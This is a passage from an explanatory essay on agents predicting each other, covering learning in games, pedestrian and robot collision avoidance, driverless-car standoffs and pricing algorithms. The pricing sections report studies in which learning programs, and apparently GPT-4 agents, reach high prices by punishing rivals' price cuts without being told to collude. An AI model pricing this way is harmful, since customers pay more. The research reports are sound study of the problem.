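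*Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) argues against the usual definition of convergence, on the grounds that players have learned a mixed strategy only if the probabilities they intend to use settle, not just the averages. But a player that always picks the best action randomises only if two actions look exactly equally good, which hardly ever happens. Fudenberg and Kreps therefore added a small random change to each player's payoffs every round, which only that player can see. Each player then has a definite preference in every round, but looks random to the other. The paper proves that, with these altered payoffs, play settles in two-action games like matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is mixed.

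In the corridor, a coin toss at every tie would be enough to stop the collisions. At each tie, the robots have a 50% chance of choosing different walls. Once they do, each has seen the other more often at the opposite wall, so both stay where they are. This fits *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Sela and Herreiner, 1999), which shows that players who remember every round almost surely coordinate with their own type in the end, but players with limited memory may not. For example, robots that count only the last three rounds never see a tie after the third round, so if they are still colliding by then, they will never toss a coin again.

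### Why acting on a prediction can spoil it

Fictitious play is a crude way to predict, but in some games no cleverer method can do better. Foster and Young published a proof of this in 2001, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. Their example is matching pennies played for snacks. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If they differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

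Suppose B seems to be alternating, and A predicts that B will show tails next. A wants to match, so A will certainly show tails. If B also predicts well, B foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction is wrong. For both players to predict well, at least one of them has to randomise.

But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly the same to it. If B ignores the cost of buying prizes and values the coke at 1.3 times as much as the chips, B must believe that A will show heads with probability exactly 1/2.3 (about 43.5%) to be indifferent. B's beliefs come from a finite record of past rounds, so B can make only a limited number of predictions. B's tastes could fall anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that one of those predictions makes B exactly indifferent is zero.

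This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Patient players are harder to analyse because they might follow elaborate patterns without randomising, and some of those patterns could be predictable. Foster and Young's theorem also covers patient players.

Let pₜ be the probabilities that A assigns to B's actions in round t, and qₜ the probabilities that B actually uses. Under the theorem's definition, A learns to predict B if the average of |pₜ − qₜ|² over the first T rounds approaches zero as T grows. A only has to forecast how likely each action is, not which one B will take, and it can make bad forecasts as long as they become rare.

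Foster and Young start from a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. They then add a small random amount to each payoff, once, before play begins. For almost every resulting set of payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never stays close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds whatever the players' initial beliefs and whatever rule they use to learn from each other's actions.

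The result is strong but narrow. In the corridor, a robot that always goes north is easy to predict, and its partner has no reason to make the prediction wrong. Foster and Young extend their theorem to any finite game whose payoffs include normally distributed random amounts, but for those games they prove only that there is some chance of failure. An outsider may also find the players' average behaviour quite regular.

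The theorem also depends on perfect rationality. If both players tossed fair coins, each could predict the other's probabilities exactly, and neither could gain more than a tiny amount by playing differently. The players in this game are unpredictable to each other because neither will give up even that tiny amount.

### A grain of truth

Eight years earlier, *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) had reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Its players are Bayesian, so they start with a probability for each strategy the others might use and update these probabilities as they watch. If the players give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use, a condition economists call a grain of truth, they eventually predict the game accurately and play close to a Nash equilibrium.

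The condition is hard to meet, because each player's strategy depends on its own beliefs about the others. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. Each will then nearly always have a definite best response, so neither is tossing a coin, and both have ruled out the other's actual strategy from the start. The economist John Nachbar argued that plausible sets of beliefs that avoid this problem are difficult to find in such games.

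*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a simpler case where this is possible, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players can be right. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if they also think the other might be playing tit for tat, the best response is no longer one of the strategies they consider, so their beliefs no longer contain a grain of truth.

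Leike and colleagues looked for a set of strategies large enough to avoid this. Their set contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out, together with the best responses to beliefs about the whole set. It relies on the reflective oracles described earlier, which can answer questions about programs that consult them.

Even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent that must also discover the rules of the game may never learn enough. If it believes an action could do permanent damage, it will never try it and so never find out whether the belief is wrong. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. They proved that such agents approach a state in which none can gain more than a little by changing strategy.

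That solved a slightly different problem from Kalai and Lehrer's, in which the players know the game and don't use Thompson sampling. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, whose authors include Leike and Taylor, acknowledges that the 2016 paper neither stated nor proved the original version correctly, and supplies a proof. In it, play can approach a mixed-strategy equilibrium even though the players don't have to randomise.

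The positive results are consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, which allows exceptions for a set of payoffs with probability zero. The payoffs that a program can describe exactly form such a set. The positive results also describe ideal agents that no real computer could run, so they prove that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle but give no method for achieving it.

### Learners that model learners

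Practical systems mostly learn by trial and error, which works best if the world stays the same. When two agents learn together, each one's world keeps changing because the other's behaviour changes as it learns. One response is LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), a 2018 training method in which an agent predicts how its own behaviour will affect the other's next learning step and takes that effect into account.

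Modelling the other agent's learning can go wrong when both agents do it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that methods of this kind often assume the other agent is an ordinary learner that does not model anyone's learning. When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes this about the other.

The two firms from earlier show the problem in simplified form. Suppose A expects B to play its best response to whatever A produces. If A produces 60, B's best response is to cut back to 30. The price will be 30 and A will earn 1,800, compared with 1,600 at the equilibrium. This works if B does follow. But if B likewise expects A to cut back, both firms produce 60, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

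A could instead model B as a LOLA agent, but then B might model A as an agent that models LOLA agents, and so on. Adding levels does not always lead to a stable answer. A later method, COLA ("consistent LOLA"), tries to find the end point directly by training two learning rules together until each correctly predicts the other's next step.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues propose a more general solution, in which an agent also predicts its own actions. These embedded agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent, its surroundings and all other agents, whereas most theories of learning treat an agent as separate from the world it learns about. If the true universe is among those the agent considers, its predictions of itself and of others become accurate together. Meulemans and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a set of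 universes that meets this condition.

An embedded agent can treat its own choices as evidence about similar agents, so it may cooperate with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma, as a superrational agent would. It doesn't need to read the copy's code. It also doesn't need to assume that the two are similar, because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

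Meulemans and colleagues proved that such agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs. An agent's predictions become accurate for what actually happens, but it may remain wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, two agents that always defect might never find out that cooperating would have worked.

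The theory is again about ideal agents, but Meulemans and colleagues think it is a useful model of agents built on language models, which learn to predict both their own actions and what they observe. Two identical deterministic robots that predict themselves would still not get past each other in the corridor, because self-prediction gives them no way to act differently from each other.

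## Pedestrians, robots and driverless cars in each other's way

Two people who meet head-on in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, correct themselves at the same moment and block each other again, just as the identical robots kept switching walls together. But people rarely do this more than a few times, because two walkers are never perfectly symmetric. One turns slightly before the other, and most people have a habit of passing on a particular side.

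### The sidestepping dance

Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015), in *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, studied this behavior in 17 pairs of students who didn't know each other. The students walked towards each other in time to a repeated tone, stepping on marked spots, until they reached a free zone where they could dodge. In half of the trials, an experimenter had told each walker which side to take, and nobody started in the wrong direction in 272 opportunities. When the walkers chose for themselves, they started in the wrong direction 57 times (21%), but they never touched each other.

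Wrong moves were most frequent when the walkers stepped in time with each other, had 2 metres of free space and had started on different feet. When two people face each other and one steps with the left foot and the other with the right, both step on the same side of the corridor. This combination therefore made the walkers' movements most alike, and also gave them the most time to predict each other. Honma and colleagues suggest that walkers with only 20 centimetres of free space only had time to react.

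In the 57 wrong moves, however, the walkers began to move sideways about half a second apart on average, and Honma and colleagues think the second walker automatically followed the first. So a difference in timing doesn't always prevent the dance, but it probably helps to end it, because a walker who is half a second behind can see the other's correction before making their own. The pair then update in turn, which settles the corridor game after one move.

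Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, recorded the whole-body movements of 45 pairs in Germany as each pair met 40 times. The dance occurred in 9.2% of meetings when the free zone was 20 centimetres long and in 8.3% when it was 80 centimetres. In pilot tests, it was rarer in zones of 1.4 or 2 metres, whereas Honma and colleagues had found the most trouble at 2 metres. The tone in Honma and colleagues' experiment may explain the difference, since Sato and colleagues let people walk at their own rhythm.

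When pairs passed smoothly, their heads turned further apart than in the other meetings. This difference appeared about 0.4 seconds before the first clear sidestep in the shorter zone and 0.3 seconds before it in the longer one. Pairs that kept facing each other until the last moment were more likely to hesitate. Walkers may use each other's head turns to predict where they are about to go, but the experiment doesn't prove this, because a turned head could just be a sign that someone has already decided. Sato and colleagues propose to test this by altering the head movements of figures in virtual reality.

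Eye contact seems to matter less than mutual anticipation. Sato and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which pairs coordinated worse when phone use disrupted their anticipation of each other, but not when sunglasses hid their eyes.

### A habit of passing on the right

In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009) measured which side people choose when passing someone. Forty volunteers in Bordeaux walked along a corridor 7.9 metres long and 1.75 metres wide, alone, then around a person standing in the middle, and then towards another walker. People slowed down mainly when someone was straight ahead of them and they had to choose a side.

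Pedestrians slightly preferred to pass a standing person on the right, and the preference was much stronger when both people were walking. *Virtual Sensing and Virtual Reality* reports that two walkers passed on the right 81% of the time, and 95% of the time when people repeated the task as figures in a virtual corridor.

A simple calculation, which is not from either paper, shows how two weak preferences can combine into a strong one. Suppose each walker independently tries their own right with probability p, and a pair that clashes tries again. The share of pairs that end up passing on the right is

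p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If p is two thirds, this is 80%, close to the observed figure. But 44% of these pairs would clash on their first attempt, whereas Sato and colleagues detected hesitation in only about 9% of meetings. The comparison is rough because the two experiments have different set-ups and count different things as a clash, but it suggests that walkers avoid each other partly by habit and partly by responding to what they see.

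Moussaïd and colleagues interpret the habit as a convention. Neither side is better to begin with, but each person benefits from preferring the side most others prefer, so a small majority tends to grow. Different regions should then settle on different sides, and people in Japan do prefer the left. The habit doesn't simply copy road traffic, because pedestrians keep right in some parts of Great Britain, where cars drive on the left.

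Like the robots' "keep right" rule, the habit fails when strangers have learned to keep to opposite sides. Moussaïd and colleagues warn that this mismatch could slow crowds at international sports events.

### How far ahead walkers look

Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014), in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, used 1,146 recorded paths in outdoor spaces and 354 through crowded bottlenecks to work out what walkers react to. For each pair of people, they calculated the time to collision, τ, which is how long the two could keep their current speeds and directions before bumping into each other. They then compared how often each value of τ occurred with how often it would occur if people ignored each other, which they estimated by pairing people who had not been in the scene at the same time.

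Short times to collision were much rarer than chance would predict, because people had already moved to avoid them. Karamouzas and colleagues converted this rarity into an "interaction energy", which measures how strongly people avoid a situation:

E(τ) = (k / τ²) × e^(−τ/τ₀)

Here k sets the units and τ₀ is about 3 seconds. When a collision is less than about a second away, halving the time roughly quadruples the energy. Distance alone predicts the reaction poorly, since two people walking side by side can be very close and hardly react to each other. Two people walking straight towards each other at a typical speed of 1.3 metres per second each are about 8 metres apart when a collision is 3 seconds away.

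Simulated walkers that followed this law formed lanes in opposing streams and slowed down in congestion, as real crowds do. The law assumes that other people will keep their current speed and direction, so it involves no nested predictions. People may sometimes think further ahead, but much of what crowds do evidently doesn't require it. This simple prediction also doesn't make walkers flip back and forth endlessly, probably in part because they change direction gradually, which works like the damping that stabilised Cournot's firms.

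### Lanes and distracted walkers

When two crowds walk towards each other, they quickly sort themselves into lanes. Someone at the front finds a way through, and others fall in behind. To test whether this sorting depends on people anticipating each other, Hisashi Murakami and colleagues distracted some of the walkers. Two groups of students met on a walkway about 9 metres long at the University of Tokyo (Greenwood, *If you look at your phone while walking*, 2021). Each group had 27 people (*Experiments show distracted pedestrians can slow people behind them*, 2021).

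In some runs, three students did single-digit sums on their phones as they walked. When they were at the front of their group, the whole group slowed sharply and lanes took longer to form. People without phones also made more sudden sidesteps. When the phone users were at the back, their distraction had no effect on how the groups passed. Murakami (2023), in *A cognitive framework to understand pedestrian crowd behavior based on mutual anticipation*, adds that the distraction reduced the overall flow of people.

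The comparison between front and back is good evidence that anticipation matters, because the same task did no harm when the phone users only had to follow someone. But looking at a phone makes a person both worse at predicting others and harder to predict. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which caused the delay.

Crowds also benefit when people are out of step. In *Robust spatial self-organization in crowds of asynchronous pedestrians*, Tomaru, Nishiyama and colleagues (2024) had two groups of 24 people walk through each other 20 times without any sound and 20 times to a metronome set at 120 beats per minute, close to people's natural pace. The walkers did not fall into step on their own. When the metronome played, they wandered less from side to side, formed more and narrower lanes, and were closer to colliding with people coming the other way. This fits the finding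 by Honma and colleagues that walkers who step in time are more likely to get in each other's way.

### Robots that freeze

A robot that crosses a busy room usually predicts where each person will go, marks those places as off limits and plans a path through the remaining space. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, so the forbidden areas grow until they cover every route. The robot then stops or makes a large detour, even though a person could have walked straight through. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010.

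*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that predicting each person's path more accurately isn't enough to get a robot through a crowd. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a robot with a gap of 40 centimetres between them, and the robot needs 60. If the robot predicts that they will keep walking as they are, it finds no path, however precise the prediction is. But each of them would move 10 centimetres aside as the robot approached, which would make the gap wide enough. The robot misses this because it predicts how they would walk if it weren't there.

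In terms of reasoning depth, this robot treats people as level-0 agents that keep walking out of habit. Trautman's solution was to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's, and to give more weight to combinations in which they all make room for each other. He tested this and other methods in 488 runs in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology during busy periods. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative robot did about as well as one that a person steered by remote control. A simpler method that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

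Another approach is to keep the robot away from places where it might get stuck. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts pedestrians' paths and uses them to mark out a "potential freezing zone" for the robot to avoid. This cautious approach helps only if there is a way around the zone.

A robot that expects people to make room will be wrong about someone who is looking at a phone. And if people learn that the robot always stops for them, they may no longer move aside. A robot therefore has to predict both where people are going and how much they are willing to adjust.

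### Sharing the dodge

When robots meet other robots, engineers can choose how both sides behave. A common method uses velocity obstacles. Robot A's velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would make it hit B if B kept its current velocity. At each step, A picks the velocity outside this set that is closest to its preferred velocity. This works well if B moves steadily and doesn't react to A. But two robots that treat each other this way may oscillate, as Snape, Guy and colleagues (2010) point out in *Independent Navigation of Multiple Robots and Virtual Agents*.

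Suppose two robots, A and B, are heading straight for each other and each dodges to its own right. They will pass if their sideways speeds add up to at least 20 centimetres per second. A assumes that B will keep going straight, so it moves aside at the full 20. B does the same, and their combined speed is 40, twice what they need. A step later, each sees the other moving out of the way, decides that it can go straight again, and turns back, which puts them on a collision course again.

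In 2008, van den Berg, Lin and Manocha removed this oscillation in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* by having each robot take half of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. Each robot chooses the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the ordinary velocity obstacle. A robot with current velocity v therefore may not choose a new velocity v′ if 2v′ − v lies inside that obstacle.

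The table applies these rules to the simplified example. It shows the sideways speeds of A and B in centimetres per second.

| Step | Both take full responsibility | Both take half | A takes full, B takes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 20, 10 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 5 |
| 3 | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 15, 7.5 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 12.5, 6.3 |

When both robots take half, each moves aside at 10 and has no reason to change. This is damping again, because each robot moves halfway to its best response. The mixed pair is briefly back on a collision course before it settles, with A doing two thirds of the dodging. If B ignores A completely, A's sideways speed goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and approaches 20. This adjustment may be too slow if the robots are already close.

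Van den Berg and colleagues proved that their method gives safe motion without oscillation, assuming the other robots reason similarly. But this doesn't guarantee progress, since two robots that stand still forever are also safe and don't oscillate.

The example also assumed that the robots dodge to compatible sides. Usually the robots are slightly offset, which makes one side easier for both. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, strengthen this effect by ruling out more velocities on the side that a robot should not take, so it is less likely to switch sides. If two identical robots meet exactly head-on, there is no offset, so they need a rule such as "keep right", or a small random error in their sensors or motors, to choose different walls.

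Sharing the effort doesn't help two robots get through a doorway that is too narrow for both. If each makes half a dodge, the two halves add up to a whole one, but if both slow to half speed, they still reach the door together. One has to go first while the other waits or backs up, so the robots need different roles.

### Standoffs between driverless cars

When driverless cars stop in front of each other, a bystander can't easily tell why. They may be waiting for each other, or one may have made a mistake or developed a fault. They are in a mutual prediction loop only if each is waiting because of what it expects the other to do.

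In early November 2026, a Tesla Cybercab and a Waymo stopped facing each other in Austin, Texas. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) quotes Chase Dowling, a passenger in the Cybercab, as saying that the Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane. A second Waymo then came up behind the Cybercab and boxed it in. If Dowling is right, the standoff began with a driving error, not with two cars yielding to each other. According to Alvarez, neither company has publicly explained the incident, so it is unknown whether the cars later waited for each other.

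The two cars also ran software from different companies, so they were not identical agents. Such meetings will probably become more common. Alvarez reports that Tesla's service had more than 1,000 vehicles registered in Texas by late October.

The cause is even less clear in an earlier case. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two stationary Waymos at a traffic light. She sat through ten green lights before calling the emergency services, and posted a video of the wait in May 2026. The video doesn't establish why the cars had stopped. Both were at the same green light, so they had no obvious need to yield to each other, and a fault or an obstruction ahead seems at least as likely an explanation.

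Qi et al. and Hayler et al. mention standoffs between cars from a single company. These fit the pattern better because the cars were facing each other in tight spaces, but only the cars' internal records could confirm what each one predicted and why it waited.

Some standoffs may result from caution that also prevents crashes. Alvarez also cites Waymo's own data, which show 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. Suppose each car in the one-lane bridge game loses 100 points in a crash instead of 10. In the symmetric equilibrium, each car then goes with probability 5/107, or about 5%. The chance of a crash falls from 9% to 0.2%, but the chance that both cars wait rises from 50% to 91%. A company could therefore be right to make its cars more patient and still need a way to decide which car goes first.

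Human drivers often give way and expect others to return the favour. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023) tested how automation affects this habit by having 150 pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles in a coordination game. Automatic braking made people give way more often, and communication helped them make concessions to each other. But with automatic steering, no reciprocity developed, and people pursued their own interests. One plausible explanation is that drivers see less reason to earn a favour when the steering system will avoid the crash anyway. Automatic steering could then make individual encounters safer while weakening the turn-taking that helps later ones go smoothly.

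### Who goes first at a junction

Right-of-way rules give drivers different roles without discussion. At a typical all-way stop in the United States, the first car to arrive goes first. If two cars arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. Both rules use differences that both drivers can already see.

The cars can still disagree about the order in which they arrived. Suppose A arrives a tenth of a second before B, which is on A's right. If A detects that it was first but B detects a tie, each calculates that it has priority, and both go. If A detects a tie but B detects that A was first, both wait. Cars with more accurate sensors would disagree less often, but wherever the cut-off for a tie is set, they could still disagree about arrivals close to it.

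When cars do arrive together, "yield to the right" settles most cases, because some car has nobody on its right.

| Cars arriving together at a crossroads | Cars with nobody on their right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two on neighbouring roads | One | That car goes first |
| Two on opposite roads | Both | Both go, unless one turns across the other's path |
| Three | One | That car goes first, and the others follow in order |
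| Four | None | Every car waits for another |

With four cars at a junction, each has to yield to the next, all the way round. If the roads look alike and all four cars are going straight on, rotating the scene by a quarter turn leaves it unchanged. The cars are then like the computers in an anonymous ring, and no deterministic rule that uses only their relative positions can pick one to go first.

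When four cars reach an unsigned junction at the same moment and all wait, human drivers break the deadlock by waving someone through or edging forward. Four identical driverless cars that each edge forward after three seconds would all move together and then all stop again. They need either a rule that singles out one car, such as "the northbound car goes first", or delays that differ at random. Traffic lights and priority signs supply such a rule in advance, so it is clear who has to wait even when four cars arrive together.

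## Pricing algorithms that respond to each other

A robot and a pedestrian both benefit when they settle on a way past each other. Pricing programs that respond to each other may instead settle on high prices, which benefit sellers but make customers pay more. The programs can also cycle through prices or raise them without limit.

The best-known case of runaway pricing involved *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. In spring 2011, Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for more than a million dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out both sellers' rules by watching the prices. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

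Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. As with the firms that overcorrected, the loop settles only if the product of the two reactions is below 1. At 27% growth a day, a price of $135 takes about 51 days to reach $23,698,655.93, where bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

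Each rule made some sense on its own. The first kept profnath's price slightly below that of its only rival for a new copy. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't have the book and charged more so that it could buy profnath's copy and still make a profit if anyone ordered one. But neither rule included an upper limit or a prediction of how the other seller would respond.

### Undercutting and jumping back up

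If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the price would have slowly fallen instead. When two firms sell the same product, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other. But once the price is close to cost, a firm may do better by raising its price sharply and letting the undercutting start again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth.

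In 1988, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analysed such cycles in a model where two firms take turns setting prices. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) uses a simple version of this model as a benchmark for competition. The table uses Klein's version with rescaled numbers. The product costs nothing to make, prices are multiples of 10, and the firm with the lower price, p, sells 60 − p units.

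| Turn | A's price | B's price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | B earns 900 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | A earns 800 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | B earns 500 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | none |
| 6 | 0 | 40 | none |

From turn 6, the pattern repeats with the firms' roles swapped. Each firm earns an average of 220 per turn. Each would earn 450 if both kept their prices at 30, and nothing if both kept them at zero. So customers pay more than cost even though the firms undercut each other in most turns.

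At the bottom of the cycle, both firms want the price to go up, but whichever raises it first lets the other undercut it and take the most profitable turn. Each firm therefore wants the other to go first, just as each car at the one-lane bridge wants the other to wait. In Maskin and Tirole's equilibria, the firms choose at random between raising the price and keeping it low.

Prices in the same market can also stay constant and high. If each firm expects the other to undercut a price cut but not to follow a price increase, neither has a reason to change its price. Whether prices cycle or stay constant depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as well as on costs and demand.

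### Learning to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would find high prices by themselves. Two firms sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm's program chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92.

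The programs used Q-learning, a standard form of trial-and-error learning. Each kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price in every situation. A situation was the pair of prices that the firms had charged in the last round, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

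Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on future profit. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their tables. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain on a scale where 0% is the profit at the one-round equilibrium and 100% is the monopoly profit. The average gain was 85%, and it stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning speeds and rates of experimentation.

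High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. To check this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both resume their learned strategies. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13%, to 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the firm that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

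The cheating program also kept its price low in the next round, before it had observed any punishment. Calvano and colleagues think it had learned to expect one. Neither program modeled the other as a decision-maker, but each program's table recorded what tended to follow each pair of prices, including the other's reactions. The programs therefore predicted each other without any nested simulation.

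Two further tests support this reading. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a rival's price cut, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When the programs gave little weight to future profits, the gain shrank, to 16% at δ = 0.35.

Although the programs were identical, they settled on the same constant price in only 28% of runs. In another 37%, they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest their prices ended up repeating in a cycle, usually of two rounds. Their random experiments gave them different histories, which broke the symmetry.

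When Calvano and colleagues tested cross-play by pairing programs that had trained with different partners, the gain initially fell from 85% to about 20%. Each original pair had learned its own arrangement, like the Hanabi agents' private codes. But the new pairs recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time. Adding competitors also lowered the gain, to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

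Klein ran a similar experiment in which the firms took turns setting prices, as in Maskin and Tirole's model, and each program saw only its rival's current price. With few possible prices, the programs often settled on a constant high price and punished price cuts. They ended up in cycles more often when more prices were possible, because each firm then had more ways to undercut its rival slightly, though average prices stayed above the competitive benchmark.

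### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no record of which stations used it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set prices. They found that most of these changes occurred around the time the software arrived.

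A station might buy software when its local market is already changing, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore based their estimates on adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

Margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted the software. For two-station markets, the team's 2020 working paper found a 28% increase when both stations had adopted and no change when only one had.

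This pattern helps rule out other explanations. If the software raised margins just by forecasting demand better, stations with no competitors and lone adopters should have benefited too. Klein adds that the increase was gradual, as expected if the programs had to learn how their rivals respond. Assad and colleagues observed only prices, so their study can't show what the software was doing. Two programs could keep prices high by punishing price cuts, or just by reacting so fast that a cut no longer attracts many customers.

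### Firms that can read each other's pricing rules

Firms can also anticipate each other without trial and error. Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, considered firms that commit to a pricing algorithm for a while, discover each other's algorithms over time, and can then revise their own. He concluded that collusion is inevitable under certain conditions. This set-up resembles the program games described earlier, except that the firms read each other's rules one at a time.

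Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, explain the result with a simpler model in which each firm can charge a high or a low price:

| Pricing game | B high | B low |
|---|---|---|
| A high | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price counts as cooperating. Suppose B starts with an algorithm that always charges the high price, and that firms rarely get a chance to revise their algorithms.

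1. A reads B's algorithm and switches to one that always charges the low price, which earns it 3.
2. B, which now earns nothing, gets its turn to revise. It can't earn more than 1 against A's algorithm, and it gets this either by always charging the low price or by matching whatever A charges. It chooses to match, because this gives A a reason to raise its price later.
3. A reads the matching algorithm. Against it, a low price earns 1 and a high price earns 2, so A goes high. A also adopts a matching algorithm, so that B can't undercut it at the next revision.

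Both firms now charge the high price, and neither has a reason to change. Each made its algorithm readable and predictable, and this predictability made undercutting pointless.

But the proof that collusion is inevitable depends on firms rarely revising their algorithms. In the example, it holds when firms put a weight of 0.4 on what happens after the next revision. At an interest rate of 5% a year, that means revising about once every 30 years. If firms revise five times a year, the weight is about 0.99, and many outcomes become possible, including competitive prices.

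Lamba and Zhuk argue that collusion is still likely. They prove that if each firm responds only to its rival's current algorithm, both earn at least the competitive profit and at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more. Without this restriction, competitive prices may depend on long, irregular sequences of threatened responses, which they consider unrealistic. The restriction is a reasonable assumption about firms, but the result depends on it.

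It is also unclear how firms would read each other's algorithms. Calvano and colleagues call the practical relevance of Salcedo's result controversial because each firm must be able to decode its rival's algorithm, which has to stay fixed in the meantime. Simple rules are easy enough to decode, and Eisen worked out both booksellers' multipliers to several decimal places without seeing any code. A rule inside a large neural network would be much harder to infer from a few weeks of prices.

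### A faster rival

Prices can also rise when firms neither collude nor punish each other. Klein describes a model by the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, in which one firm can update its prices more often than the other. The slower firm sets its price knowing that the faster one will respond to it.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from their work. Two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. A firm that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells 60 − 5p + 4p′ units. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 10 and earns 500. Now suppose A sets its price first and B always responds with the price that earns B the most, which is (60 + 4p)/10 when A charges p.

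| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 10 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| A chooses, then B responds | 12.35 | 10.94 | 519 | 599 |

Firm A raises its price because firm B will respond with a smaller increase. Both earn more, but B, which undercuts A slightly, gains more than A. Each firm plays its best response to an accurate prediction, and neither threatens the other.

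In Brown and MacKay's model, firms choose to update their prices at different speeds because breaking the symmetry benefits both of them, though it makes their customers worse off. Brown and MacKay also found patterns consistent with the model in online shops' prices. A difference in speed alone does not explain the German results, however, because margins there didn't change when only one of two stations adopted the software.

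### Language models that set prices

The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no training for the task, in the same kind of market. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw the prices of the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits. Each also wrote notes on its plans for its next turn. The agents did not know that their competitor was a computer program.

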